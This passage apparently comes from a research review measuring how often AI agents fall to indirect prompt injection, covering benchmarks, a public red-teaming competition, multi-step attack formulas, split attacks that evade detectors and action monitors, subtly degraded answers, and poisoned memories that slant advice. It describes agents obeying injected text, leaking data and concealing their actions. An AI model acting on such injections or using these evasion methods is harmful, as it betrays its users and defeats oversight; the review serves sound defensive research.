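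They ran the attack on all 949 AgentDojo pairs. They also tried six handwritten templates and a random search that used the same scoring but no training.

| Target model | Best template | Random search | Trained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.60% | 34.04% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.87% | 45.84% | 50.37% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.48% | 45.03% | 47.97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.01% | 34.04% | 39.62% |
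| GPT-5-nano | 1.60% | 4.84% | 11.49% |

A stronger attacker could break about 40% of the pairs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which would have looked fairly safe if tested only with templates. Random search accounts for 26 of the 32 percentage points gained over templates, so most of the increase didn't come from training. The number of tries is part of the explanation, because both adaptive methods could query the agent up to 260 times per pair, whereas a template is one fixed text. Training mattered more on GPT-5-nano. In the bank tasks, picking the best of many texts from the untrained attacker broke 17.4% of pairs, compared with 36.6% for the full method.

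Allowing many tries also distorts utility under attack. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the bank tasks and behind an extra filter, the trained attack reached an ASR of 12.6%, and utility was 98.5% under attack compared with 75% without one. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward, which also favoured texts that let the agent finish the user's task. But they counted a pair as a success for the user if any one of the attacks achieved both goals, which gave the agent many more chances than a single clean run, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent does the user's tasks better when attacked.

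On Qwen3-4B, the success rate seems to level off even with better attacks. The trained attack succeeded on 42.5% of the same 80 pairs that Hofer and colleagues used, and an evolutionary search succeeded on 40.0%. Neither beat TAP with GPT-5 as the attacker. Some of the remaining attacks may have failed because a small model has trouble making correct tool calls. Running each injected task on its own as a control could show whether this happened.

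A more recent attack did much better on large models. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps a library of strategies from earlier attacks and gets ten attempts at each new case. On 30 AgentDojo cases, it succeeded in 53.3% of them against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, so weak attacks explain much of the earlier low rates on GPT models. Against Claude Opus 4.5 it succeeded in only one case (3.3%), even though its library came partly from attacks on the closely related Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

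### A public competition

People can also invent attacks that automated searches miss. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, across 41 scenarios in which agents called tools, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. They had more information than most real attackers, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. But the agent had only one turn to act, and in most scenarios it also had to write a final message that hid what it had done.

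The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both rates would have been higher without the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those passed the concealment check. Opus 4.5 took it in roughly 2% of attempts, and only about a quarter of those passed. AgentDojo has no such rule, so its rates aren't directly comparable with these.

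The rates also count every exploratory attempt, including those by beginners, so the share of scenarios that someone eventually broke better shows what determined attackers can do. Participants broke all 37 of the main scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 on Opus 4.5, after an average of about 325 attempts per scenario on Opus. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of working attacks.

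Wang and colleagues later ran their automated system on 21 of these scenarios. It broke 28.6% of them on Sonnet 4.5 at the first attempt, which they compare with 1.0% for the human participants. This comparison favours the system, because the human figure includes all the participants' trial and error, while the system had already practised on Sonnet 4.5 using the other 20 scenarios. Within ten attempts, it broke 42.9% of the scenarios on Sonnet 4.5 and again only one on Opus 4.5.

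Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to test transfer. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. This asymmetry fits Hofer and colleagues' finding that attacks from a small open model fail on GPT-5 and Claude, and extends it to readable text. It also means that attacks that transfer poorly from one model to another may still transfer in the opposite direction. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, attack texts developed on GPT-5-nano succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 10% of the time on new tasks for GPT-5-nano itself.

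Some of the transfer in the competition may have occurred because participants could adapt an attack that had beaten one model for use on the next. Still, 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attackers evidently don't always need text fitted to the task, though Hofer and colleagues found that fitted text worked best on GPT-5. Part of the difference may be because most of the competition's models ran with reasoning turned off, whereas Hofer and colleagues gave GPT-5 a medium amount of reasoning.

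Success rates also varied by kind of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on agents operating a computer and 2.5% on coding agents. This order varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was most vulnerable when operating a computer, at 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when calling tools.

A model's general ability didn't reliably predict its resistance to attacks. Across 13 models, the correlation between scores on graduate-level science questions and attack success rates was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. But when Dziemian and colleagues re-ran the winning attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

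### Agents with a command line

AgentDojo gives an agent a fixed set of tools, such as tools for sending email and reading a calendar. Many coding agents instead have a command line that lets them run almost any program. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested these agents on 40 long tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server. The researchers hid 56 different attacks in files, settings and program output, with goals such as stealing passwords or creating an administrator account.

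The study covers 19 models and 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no added defence. In the undefended runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to an LLM judge, and 15.4% according to programs that looked for concrete traces such as a stolen file. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | ASR, LLM judge | ASR, program check | User's task completed under attack (LLM judge) |
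|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |

A spending limit cut Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so its low attack success rate (ASR) isn't evidence of safety. Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks, but it completed the user's task much less often under attack than in clean runs, where it completed 75% of tasks. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time, so most failed attacks failed for other reasons. Models that take longer on ordinary tasks tended to have higher ASRs, although the study doesn't show that length was the cause.

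Fixed attacks, run once for each combination, succeeded against GPT-5 about 26% of the time, which is surprising because optimised attacks on the same model in AgentDojo succeeded less than 5% of the time. Lenient judging can't explain the higher rate, since the program check gives nearly the same figure. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions in files and tool output for requirements of the task, and carried them out alongside the user's work. Hofer and colleagues' attack similarly disguised a file deletion as a calendar requirement. Software projects contain many files with instructions on what to install or run first, so following such instructions is often part of the job. An agent that only has to look up a calendar entry has less reason to follow instructions in what it reads.

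The software that connects the model to its tools also affected whether attacks worked. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 successful attacks and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% worked again. The commercial tools may not account for the whole drop, because the sample contained only successful attacks, and some would have failed on a second run anyway. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successful attacks didn't always work again on the same model.

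### Developers' own figures

AI companies report injection tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat gives results from Anthropic's card for two kinds of agent:

| Agent | Attempts | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | none | 0% |
| Operating a computer, with extended reasoning | 1 | none | 17.8% |
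| Operating a computer, with extended reasoning | 200 | none | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer, with extended reasoning | 200 | on | 57.1% |

The same model looks invulnerable in one setting and easy to break in the other. If each computer-use attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, ten attempts would have broken about 86% of the scenarios. But about a fifth were still unbroken after 200 attempts, so some scenarios were much harder to break than others. Both figures for 200 attempts are multiples of 1/14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. In that case, the safeguards protected just three more scenarios, too few to estimate precisely how much they help.

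Digital Applied (2026) lists a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks in coding against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, so it matters a lot whether 0.41% is the share of attempts or of scenarios, but Digital Applied doesn't specify this or whether safeguards were on. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. On coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

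OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also depended on the setting. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely succeeded, but those that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A high score against direct injection in a chatbot would therefore not have reliably predicted the model's safety as an agent.

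## What changes when an attack needs many steps?

An attack that needs several actions in a row can fail at any of them, but an agent that works for longer also reads more outside text, any of which may contain an injection.

### Two formulas

If an attack needs *k* steps in a row, then

P(attack completed) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ,

where *p*₁ is the success rate of the first step, and each later *p* is the success rate of that step among the runs that completed all the earlier ones. Because the rates are conditional, the formula is correct whether or not the steps are independent. Errors arise when researchers test each step separately and multiply the results. Suppose an agent accepts a hidden instruction in half of all runs, and then does everything it asks. Separate tests of three steps would each give 50%, which suggests that 12.5% of attacks would be completed, but the true figure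 is 50%.

If an agent meets *n* independent chances to be compromised, each with probability *p*, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each page has a 5% chance of compromising an agent, an agent that reads 50 pages has about a 92% chance of being compromised. This assumes every page contains an injection. If only one page in 100 does, the average chance per page falls to 0.05% and the risk over 50 pages falls to about 2.5%.

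It also assumes that the pages are independent. Suppose that on 10% of tasks each page has a 50% chance of compromising the agent, and on the other 90% no page does. The average is still 5% per page, but after 50 pages only about 10% of the agents have been compromised, because the extra pages mostly compromise the same agents again. Successes in the repeated attacks on GPT-5 in AgentDojo were also concentrated in a minority of task pairs, though the pattern was milder. Correlation therefore tends to help an attacker who needs several steps in a row to succeed, and to hurt one who needs only one success in many tries.

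In a long task, an attack can need several steps to succeed but also get many chances. If an attack needs three steps that each succeed half the time, a single injection works 12.5% of the time, but at least one of ten independent injections works about 74% of the time. An agent that reads malicious pages all day may therefore be poorly protected even if attacks had a low completion rate in a test with one injection.

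### A theft in two steps

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest early measurement of an attack's separate steps, though the models it tested are now obsolete. The researchers paired 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. In 32 of these, the attacker wants private data, such as medical records, which the agent must fetch and then email to the attacker. Each test starts just after the agent has received the injected text. If the agent fetches the data, GPT-4 makes up a realistic tool result, and the researchers check whether the agent's next action sends it.

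The table shows results for an "enhanced" setting, in which a standard phrase reinforces the attacker's instruction.

| Agent | Data fetched | Data sent, once fetched | Theft completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.5% | 65.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4, told in its prompt how to use tools | 60.7% | 98.2% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, trained to use tools | 10.1% | 100% | 10.1% |
| Claude 2 | 5.1% | 46.4% | 2.4% |

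For Llama 2 70B, a test that stopped after the first step would have overstated the number of completed thefts by about half (64.5 ÷ 41.9 = 1.54). Much of the drop after the first step came from unusable output. Only 53% of the model's first responses in this setting were valid, and the rest broke the required format, repeated the user's tool call or had no real content. Among valid outputs, the model fetched the data 98.3% of the time and completed the theft 81.7% of the time, so the same test would have overstated completed thefts by only a fifth. Llama 2 70B mostly failed because it used its tools incorrectly, so a model with the same judgement but better formatting would have been far more dangerous.

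GPT-4 almost always sent the data once it had fetched it, fetching it in 60.7% of attacks and completing the theft in 59.6%. If sending had been an independent step with the same 60.7% chance, GPT-4 would have completed only 37%. The attacker's message asked for both actions at once, so an agent that had begun to obey it had little reason to stop halfway. Claude 2 often stopped after fetching the data, but it got that far in only about 28 cases, too few to say much about why. No attack in the benchmark has more than two steps, so these results can't show whether an agent would complete a longer one.

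Zhan and colleagues also found that an attack's success depended more on what the user had asked for than on what the attacker wanted. Attacks worked more often when the injected text was in a field that can hold almost anything, such as the body of a tweet, than in a narrow one, such as the name of a calendar event. An agent that reads 50 tweets for one request therefore faces 50 similar risks, and the second formula overstates the danger in that case.

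### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

The gap between starting and completing an attack was much wider for web agents. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested agents on working copies of a code-hosting site and a discussion forum, where the attacker could only post content as an ordinary user would. They scored separately whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task and whether the attacker achieved the final goal, such as deleting a project. Attacks diverted the agent in up to 86% of cases, but agents completed the attacker's full goal much less often, which *WASP* calls "security by incompetence".

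The two scores alone can't show that an agent was incompetent, because it might have recognised the attack and abandoned it. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, offers better evidence. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. The user asks for help with a job such as installing software, and the agent looks up instructions on a website, where an attacker has added a harmful step. A program checks whether the harm occurred, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent tried to cause it. In the main test, the agent starts on the page with the injection and runs each of 864 cases three times. An attack counts as successful if it works in any of the three runs.

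GPT-4o tried to carry out 92.5% of the attacks and completed 66.2%. The gap between attempts and completions depended heavily on the attacker's goal. On the forum, GPT-4o tried to damage the user's files or settings in 95% of cases and succeeded in 90%. It tried to leak private files in 88% of cases and never succeeded. Deleting a file can take a single command, whereas leaking one means finding it, copying its contents and posting them somewhere the attacker can read. Since GPT-4o attempted both about equally often, limited ability explains the difference in success much better than resistance does. In the chat application, where sending a file to someone is easier, 30% of the leaks succeeded.

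### Which stage stops an attack?

Liao and colleagues then ran 50 of the cases from the beginning, so that the agent had to find the page itself, and sorted the outcomes by hand. They kept adding new models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Their counts are enough to calculate each factor in the first formula. In the table, each of the first three percentages is a share of the runs that passed the previous stage, and the last is their product.

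| Agent | Reached the injection | Followed it | Completed the attack | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI), safety checks ignored | 78% | 59% | 91% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60% ASR) because ten of its runs ended abruptly and don't belong to any stage.

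Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate (ASR) for different reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed nearly every injection it reached, but it often got lost on the way or failed to finish the attack. With the same judgement and perfect computer-use skills, its ASR would have been 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 was close to such an agent. Opus 4.6 always reached the page with the injection. It followed the injection in half of the runs and always finished those attacks. In the other half, it identified the injection in its reasoning and kept to the user's task. Attacks on Opus 4.6 therefore failed only because it resisted them, so better computer-use skills would not raise its ASR.

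More capable models thus tend to finish the attacks they start, at least on these tasks. Whether they are safer overall depends on how much they also improve at resisting attacks. Opus 4.5 had become better at finishing attacks without becoming much better at resisting them, and it had the highest ASR of all the models.

These rates are high partly because Liao and colleagues picked the 50 cases on which attacks had worked best in the main test. They also wrote each attack to look like a required part of the user's task. Only 3.3% of the automated attacks on AgentDojo cases succeeded against Opus 4.5, so the 83% rate is better evidence of the danger of following a stranger's installation instructions than of the model's vulnerability in general. With 50 cases or fewer per agent, differences of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

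*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks into seven stages, more than anyone has measured. They include the initial injection, searching the victim's system, spreading to other systems and the final harm. In another stage, persistence, the attacker plants text in the agent's memory so that it returns in later sessions. Such an attack can finish in a later task, so a benchmark that resets the agent after every run would record it as a failure. The paper uses the stages to classify attacks and doesn't give success rates that could go into the formula.

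### Questions and changes of course

Some protections exist only because an agent's work takes time, such as the agent's chance to stop and ask a question. About 30% of the attacks that Zhan and colleagues first drafted lacked a detail that the tool required. For example, an instruction to sell bitcoin didn't say which currency to sell it for. The agent had to ask, and the attack failed. The researchers added the missing details because they wanted to measure resistance, not gaps in the attacker's instructions. That was reasonable, but their rates therefore apply to attackers who know what each tool needs. A careless attacker would do worse, especially against a model like GPT-5 that tends to ask for more details.

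Operator asks the user to approve important actions, and a separate check warns the user about possible injections. With these features on, 33 of the 50 runs stopped at a question or warning, and the ASR fell from 42% to 10%. Liao and colleagues assumed that a user who saw such a message would block the attack. For a user who clicks "approve" out of habit, the ASR would still be 42%.

An agent can also begin the attacker's task and then go back to the user's. If it had a 10% chance of doing so at each of four remaining steps, about a third of the attacks it began would never finish (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). Such reversals are difficult to measure, because an agent that completes the user's task may have completed the attacker's too. GPT-5 often completed both on INFUSE, the benchmark of agents with a command line.

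INFUSE shows that many attacks stop partway. Across runs with and without defences, the LLM judge flagged 8,573 as compromised, and in 39% of these the program found none of the traces it looked for, such as a stolen file. When Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of 50 disagreements between the judge and the program, the most common explanation for such cases was that the agent had adopted the attacker's goal or begun to act on it without producing the expected result. The agent may have reconsidered, made a mistake or reached its limit on steps or spending, and the two scores can't distinguish these possibilities. To tell them apart, a benchmark would have to record why the agent stopped, as Liao and colleagues did by hand for their 50 cases.

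### Do longer tasks make agents easier to compromise?

INFUSE found that a given model was no more likely to be compromised on longer tasks. Within each model, the correlation between length and compromise was approximately zero, across 21,532 runs. Models that took more steps on the ordinary, unattacked tasks did have higher ASRs, with a correlation of about 0.50. But if repeated exposure were the main danger, attacks should also succeed more often when the same model works on a longer task.

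The first correlation therefore probably reflects some difference between the models. For example, models that work through a task in many small steps may also be more inclined to read every file and follow any instructions in it. The correlation, 0.50, could also be due to chance, because the published comparison covers only about 15 models. Nguyen and colleagues don't treat either result as causal and call for controlled experiments.

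However, the lack of a correlation within models doesn't refute the second formula. INFUSE generally gives each run one attack, placed in the files or program output, so a longer run adds ordinary work but no more attacks. To test repeated exposure, researchers would have to keep the task fixed and vary the number of injections the agent reads.

The type of task mattered far more than its length. The average attack success rate ranged from 4.6% on an image-processing task to 51.6% on one that involved technical writing. It was also high for installing software dependencies (47.9%) and mostly below 15% for fixing bugs. Some of this variation may reflect how often agents opened the poisoned file, since an agent that never opens it can't be compromised by it. The tasks also faced somewhat different sets of attacks, because not every attack suited every task.

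### Attacks spread over several inputs

An attacker can also split an attack into harmless-looking parts and place them in different inputs. The first formula suggests this should be unreliable. If an attack has three parts and the agent reads and uses each one 70% of the time, it will use all three only 34% of the time.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ECLIPSE*, found that such attacks can still be very reliable when the attacker has enough control. They tested 120 harmful tasks, 96.7% of which involve at least five tool calls, and counted an attack as successful only if it produced all the main effects the attacker wanted. They split each attack between the user's request and text supplied by the tools. Across seven models with no external safety filter, the success rate ranged from 77.5% of tasks (Claude Sonnet 5) to 96.7% (DeepSeek). A plain harmful instruction in one place never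 worked on Claude Sonnet 5 and worked 5.8% of the time on GPT-5.6 Luna. To complete 77.5% of five-step attacks, an agent must get through each step about 95% of the time.

The attacker in this study is the user and also controls the tools' descriptions and results, which gives them influence over the agent at every step. The results therefore don't show that an outsider could do the same with a poisoned web page. Control of the tool text accounts for most of the success. On DeepSeek with a safety filter, the written request alone succeeded 27.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% when the attacker also controlled the tool text. The tools were also simulated, so they may have failed less often than real ones. In two widely used open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, the attack succeeded 68.5% and 62.3% of the time without a filter.

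Needing more steps didn't seem to hinder the attack much. Zhao and colleagues also ran it on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark whose tasks all need fewer than five tool calls. On DeepSeek with the filter, the attack succeeded 58.1% of the time, compared with 69.2% on the longer tasks. If every step carried the same risk of failure, the first formula would predict a lower success rate on the longer tasks. However, the two benchmarks differ in more than length, and the researchers designed the attack for long tasks.

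Splitting an attack into steps also makes it harder to detect. When a detector screened the prompt text for injected instructions, the attack still succeeded 85.8% of the time. A monitor that checked the agent's actions as a sequence cut the rate to 43.3%. It still missed many attacks because the early actions fitted the stated task and the harmful one came near the end.

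## Can an attack lower quality without being noticed?

An attacker who only wants to make the user's answer slightly wrong doesn't need a long chain of harmful actions. The user still gets a summary, a recommendation or some code, and may have no reason to suspect anything. Lower quality is the attacker's goal here, whereas in a jailbreak the model's loss of ability makes it less useful to the attacker.

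### Four ways to make an answer worse

Suppose ten customers review a kettle and three say it leaks. A good summary would be "Buyers like the fast boil but three of ten report leaks." An attack could make such summaries worse in four ways.

| Form | What happens to the summary |
|---|---|
| Wrong detail | It reports leaks from one buyer in ten |
| Slant | It mentions the leaks but calls the kettle the best choice anyway |
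| Omission | It praises the fast boil and leaves out the leaks |
| General rise in errors | Any one summary may be right, but across thousands of products more of them contain some mistake |

Many benchmarks would record all four as failed attacks. For example, a benchmark might use a review that contains an instruction to print a link to another shop, and count the attack as successful only if the link appears. If the model never prints the link, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0%. But the instruction may have led the model to disregard the whole review and leave its complaint about the leak out of the summary, in which case the attack made the summary worse.

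Utility under attack can also fail to reflect the damage if it is measured by word overlap. Changing "three" to "one" in the good summary leaves ten of its eleven words in place, so the altered summary gets a Rouge-1 score of 0.91. An accurate rewording, "Quick to boil, though three in ten buyers mention leaking", scores only 0.38.

Some classifications of attacks allow for these cases. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) lists biased framing of an uploaded document separately from refusals, replaced content and links to outside sites. In Chang and colleagues' scheme, an attack can stay on the user's topic, change only the content of the output, and let the user's task finish. Most of the nine benchmarks they examined cover only a small part of the possible attacks.

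### Errors that stay on the subject

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NTBench, a benchmark in which each attack asks for something close to the correct answer. Starting from a correct answer to the user's request, a language model proposed altered versions, each with an instruction asking for that version. Some alterations make the answer incorrect, and others make it harmful. In one case, a bank customer wants to set up a recurring payment of 50 starting on 1 April. The incorrect version starts it a day late, and the harmful version pays 51. An ordinary benchmark attack on the same request changes the customer's password.

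An altered answer may still be acceptable, so the researchers filtered the proposals with automated checks and human review. Three experts then audited 600 of the remaining proposals. They confirmed that 91% of the incorrect targets for text tasks and 98% of those for agents were wrong. They also confirmed that 87% of the harmful targets for text tasks and 92% of those for agents were harmful.

The text tasks came from ten datasets and included answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. For each task, the researchers tried three attacks of each kind, along with three unrelated instructions from existing benchmarks. They put each instruction, without jailbreak wording, in a document or tool result, and used the same attacks on every model. An attempt counted as successful only if the specified change appeared with the attack but not without it. The table shows how often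 at least one of the three attempts succeeded, in the order unrelated / incorrect / harmful. AgentDyn is a set of agent tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life.

| Model | Text tasks | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% / 36.7% / 18.4% | 1.6% / 21.5% / 5.2% | 6.3% / 31.6% / 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% / 33.0% / 13.9% | 2.3% / 32.4% / 5.7% | 2.1% / 32.0% / 14.7% |
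| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% / 9.6% / 4.3% | 1.5% / 10.9% / 4.1% | 1.0% / 16.8% / 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% / 19.2% / 4.1% | 1.5% / 7.5% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 16.5% / 4.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% / 35.7% / 12.7% | 4.4% / 27.6% / 12.8% | 0.0% / 41.0% / 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% / 51.3% / 32.8% | 5.9% / 32.2% / 8.3% | 1.0% / 43.4% / 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% / 36.2% / 14.5% | 1.5% / 16.4% / 8.3% | 0.0% / 35.3% / 11.8% |

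Attacks seeking an incorrect answer worked more often than attacks giving unrelated instructions, on every model and in all ten text datasets. Even Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, gave the attacker's wrong answer in more than a third of the text tasks. One attempt at an incorrect answer also worked more often than three attempts at an unrelated instruction. On code completion, GPT-5.6 Sol never followed an unrelated instruction, but it wrote the attacker's incorrect line in 57% of tasks and the attacker's harmful line in 49%.

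Agents were not consistently safer than plain models against these attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's incorrect-outcome rate was about 32–33% in all three settings, and Claude Opus 5's was lower on AgentDojo but similar on AgentDyn. These attacks only require the agent to change one detail of a call it was about to make, unlike a hijack that needs several unfamiliar actions.

A smaller change may also be easier to cause. Gong and colleagues used Meta-SecAlign to measure how much less probable, on a logarithmic scale, each target was than the correct answer. The median gap was 53–74% smaller for incorrect targets than for unrelated ones. This fits the earlier results on labels, where a tuned attack succeeded mainly when the attacker's label was already close to being the model's choice. It also fits the tests on GPT-5 in AgentDojo, where text that suited the user's task worked best.

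### Was closeness the reason?

The two kinds of attack differed in preparation as well as closeness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness. The model that wrote the NTBench attacks was given each request, the relevant document and a correct answer, while the unrelated instructions came from a general pool. Testing instructions that were written for the same document but had an unrelated goal would show how much of the gap comes from tailoring.

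The scoring also differed for agents. An NTBench attack on a tool call counted as a success if the agent made one specified call with the right key details, whereas an attack unrelated to the user's task had to produce the required change in the environment. The researchers also discarded NTBench attacks that another model couldn't carry out when told to. The results for agents therefore probably overstate the advantage of staying close to the user's task.

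An attacker with a fixed goal may gain little from this approach. Someone who wants a customer's password has no use for a payment that starts a day late. The harmful targets are closer to what attackers want, but their advantage over unrelated instructions was smaller. On Claude Opus 5, the rate for text tasks rose only from 2.4% to 4.1%. Gong and colleagues don't claim that their method would help with a predetermined goal.

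NTBench also doesn't measure whether users would notice an attack. An attack counts as successful if the specified change appears, however odd the rest of the answer is. A reader who hadn't seen the planning notes would probably miss a changed starting time in an event announcement, but nobody tested this with readers.

### Slanted answers from a false memory

Some assistants store facts about their users and draw on them in later conversations. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave assistants false memories that served an attacker's goal, such as a made-up preference for a certain brand. They then held 200 conversations with each of six models, half on subjects close to the attacker's goal. Another model rated the goal's influence from 1 (none or very little) to 4 (dominant).

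| Model | Some influence (2–4) | Clear influence (3–4) | Some influence, related request | Some influence, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.0% | 18.5% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.5% | 22.5% | 69% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.5% | 32.0% | 78% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 31.0% | 83% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.5% | 38.0% | 85% | 6% |

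Three models showed some influence in more than 40% of conversations. On average, goals that promoted a product or brand had the most influence (41.5%), closely followed by invented personal attributes such as a health condition (40.0%). The overall rates depend on the even split between related and unrelated requests, so a user who rarely asked about the subject would see far less influence. The memory was also already in the model's context in these tests.

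The low rates on unrelated requests suggest that the judge rarely reported influence where there was none. But a brand is more likely to come up by chance when the user asks about that sort of product, so the same conversations without the false memory would be a better control. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with people's (a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this check used only 50 human ratings.

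An instruction hidden in a document leads the assistant to store the false fact in memory, where it can influence later conversations that don't include the document. For related requests, the whole sequence from reading the document to giving an influenced answer succeeded 41–74% of the time, depending on the model. The assistant's mistake is to accept the preference as the user's own, since using a stored preference in later answers is what a personalised assistant should do.

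### Planted opinions and planted evidence

Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORY Wins All*, compared poisoned memories with clean ones. Their attacker posts ordinary-looking opinions on social media and persuades the user to install a skill, a reusable set of instructions for an agent, that summarises social media posts. The skill saves the attacker's opinions to the agent's memory. The researchers then asked the agent for product recommendations and for opinions on celebrity rumours, politics and public figures, and counted how often its answers supported the attacker's position.

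With GPT-5.5, this happened 41.8% of the time with a clean memory and 91.0% with a poisoned one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 16.6% and 98.6%. The attack added 49 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 82 for Claude, although their rates with a poisoned memory were similar.

Posting opinions without the skill achieved little in this test. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash summarised feeds that contained the opinions, but didn't use the skill's method of selecting and recording them, its answers took the attacker's side only 3–22% of the time. In three of the four categories, that was less often than with a clean memory.

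Seo and colleagues also tested summaries of 120 emails. With a memory favouring the attacker's side, GPT-5.5's summaries supported that side in 33.3% of cases about celebrities. The emails appear to be equally divided between supporting, neutral and opposing ones, so a perfectly faithful summariser would produce the same figure. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries supported the favoured side in 73–100% of cases, depending on the subject, which is more than faithful summaries would. GPT-5.5 did much worse when drafting emails for a user who had expressed no view, leaning towards the planted opinion in at least 93% of cases. This may be because a draft, unlike a summary, has no source text to constrain it.

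The model's prior knowledge also affected the results. Planted support for well-known conspiracy claims swayed the answer only 28% of the time, compared with 63% when the researchers replaced the recognisable names with invented ones. It may therefore be easier to slant a model's advice about an unfamiliar product than to change its account of a famous event.

An attacker can also slant advice without using memory. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the top ten search results with fabricated pages. The share of answers that recommended the attacker's product or service ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, hidden instructions worked 0.3% of the time, compared with 37.2% for fabricated sources that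 cited one another, so a test limited to injected instructions would have shown almost no danger.

The researchers also scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer moved towards the attacker's product compared with a run without fabricated pages. Failed attacks moved the answer by only 0.014 on average. But when the fabricated sources cited one another, 15.0% of failed attacks moved it by at least 0.3. Hidden instructions had almost no average effect, and 2.5% of their failed attacks moved the answer that far, which gives a rough idea of ordinary variation. After allowing for that variation, the yes/no score missed roughly one in six of the answers that the linked sources had influenced.

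The slant in these answers was not especially well hidden. A separate model that wasn't told whether an attack had taken place rated their credibility at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.79 for answers where the attack had failed. The models that wrote the slanted answers rated them about 0.31 higher than the outside model did, so asking a model to check its own advice would be less reliable than asking an outside model.

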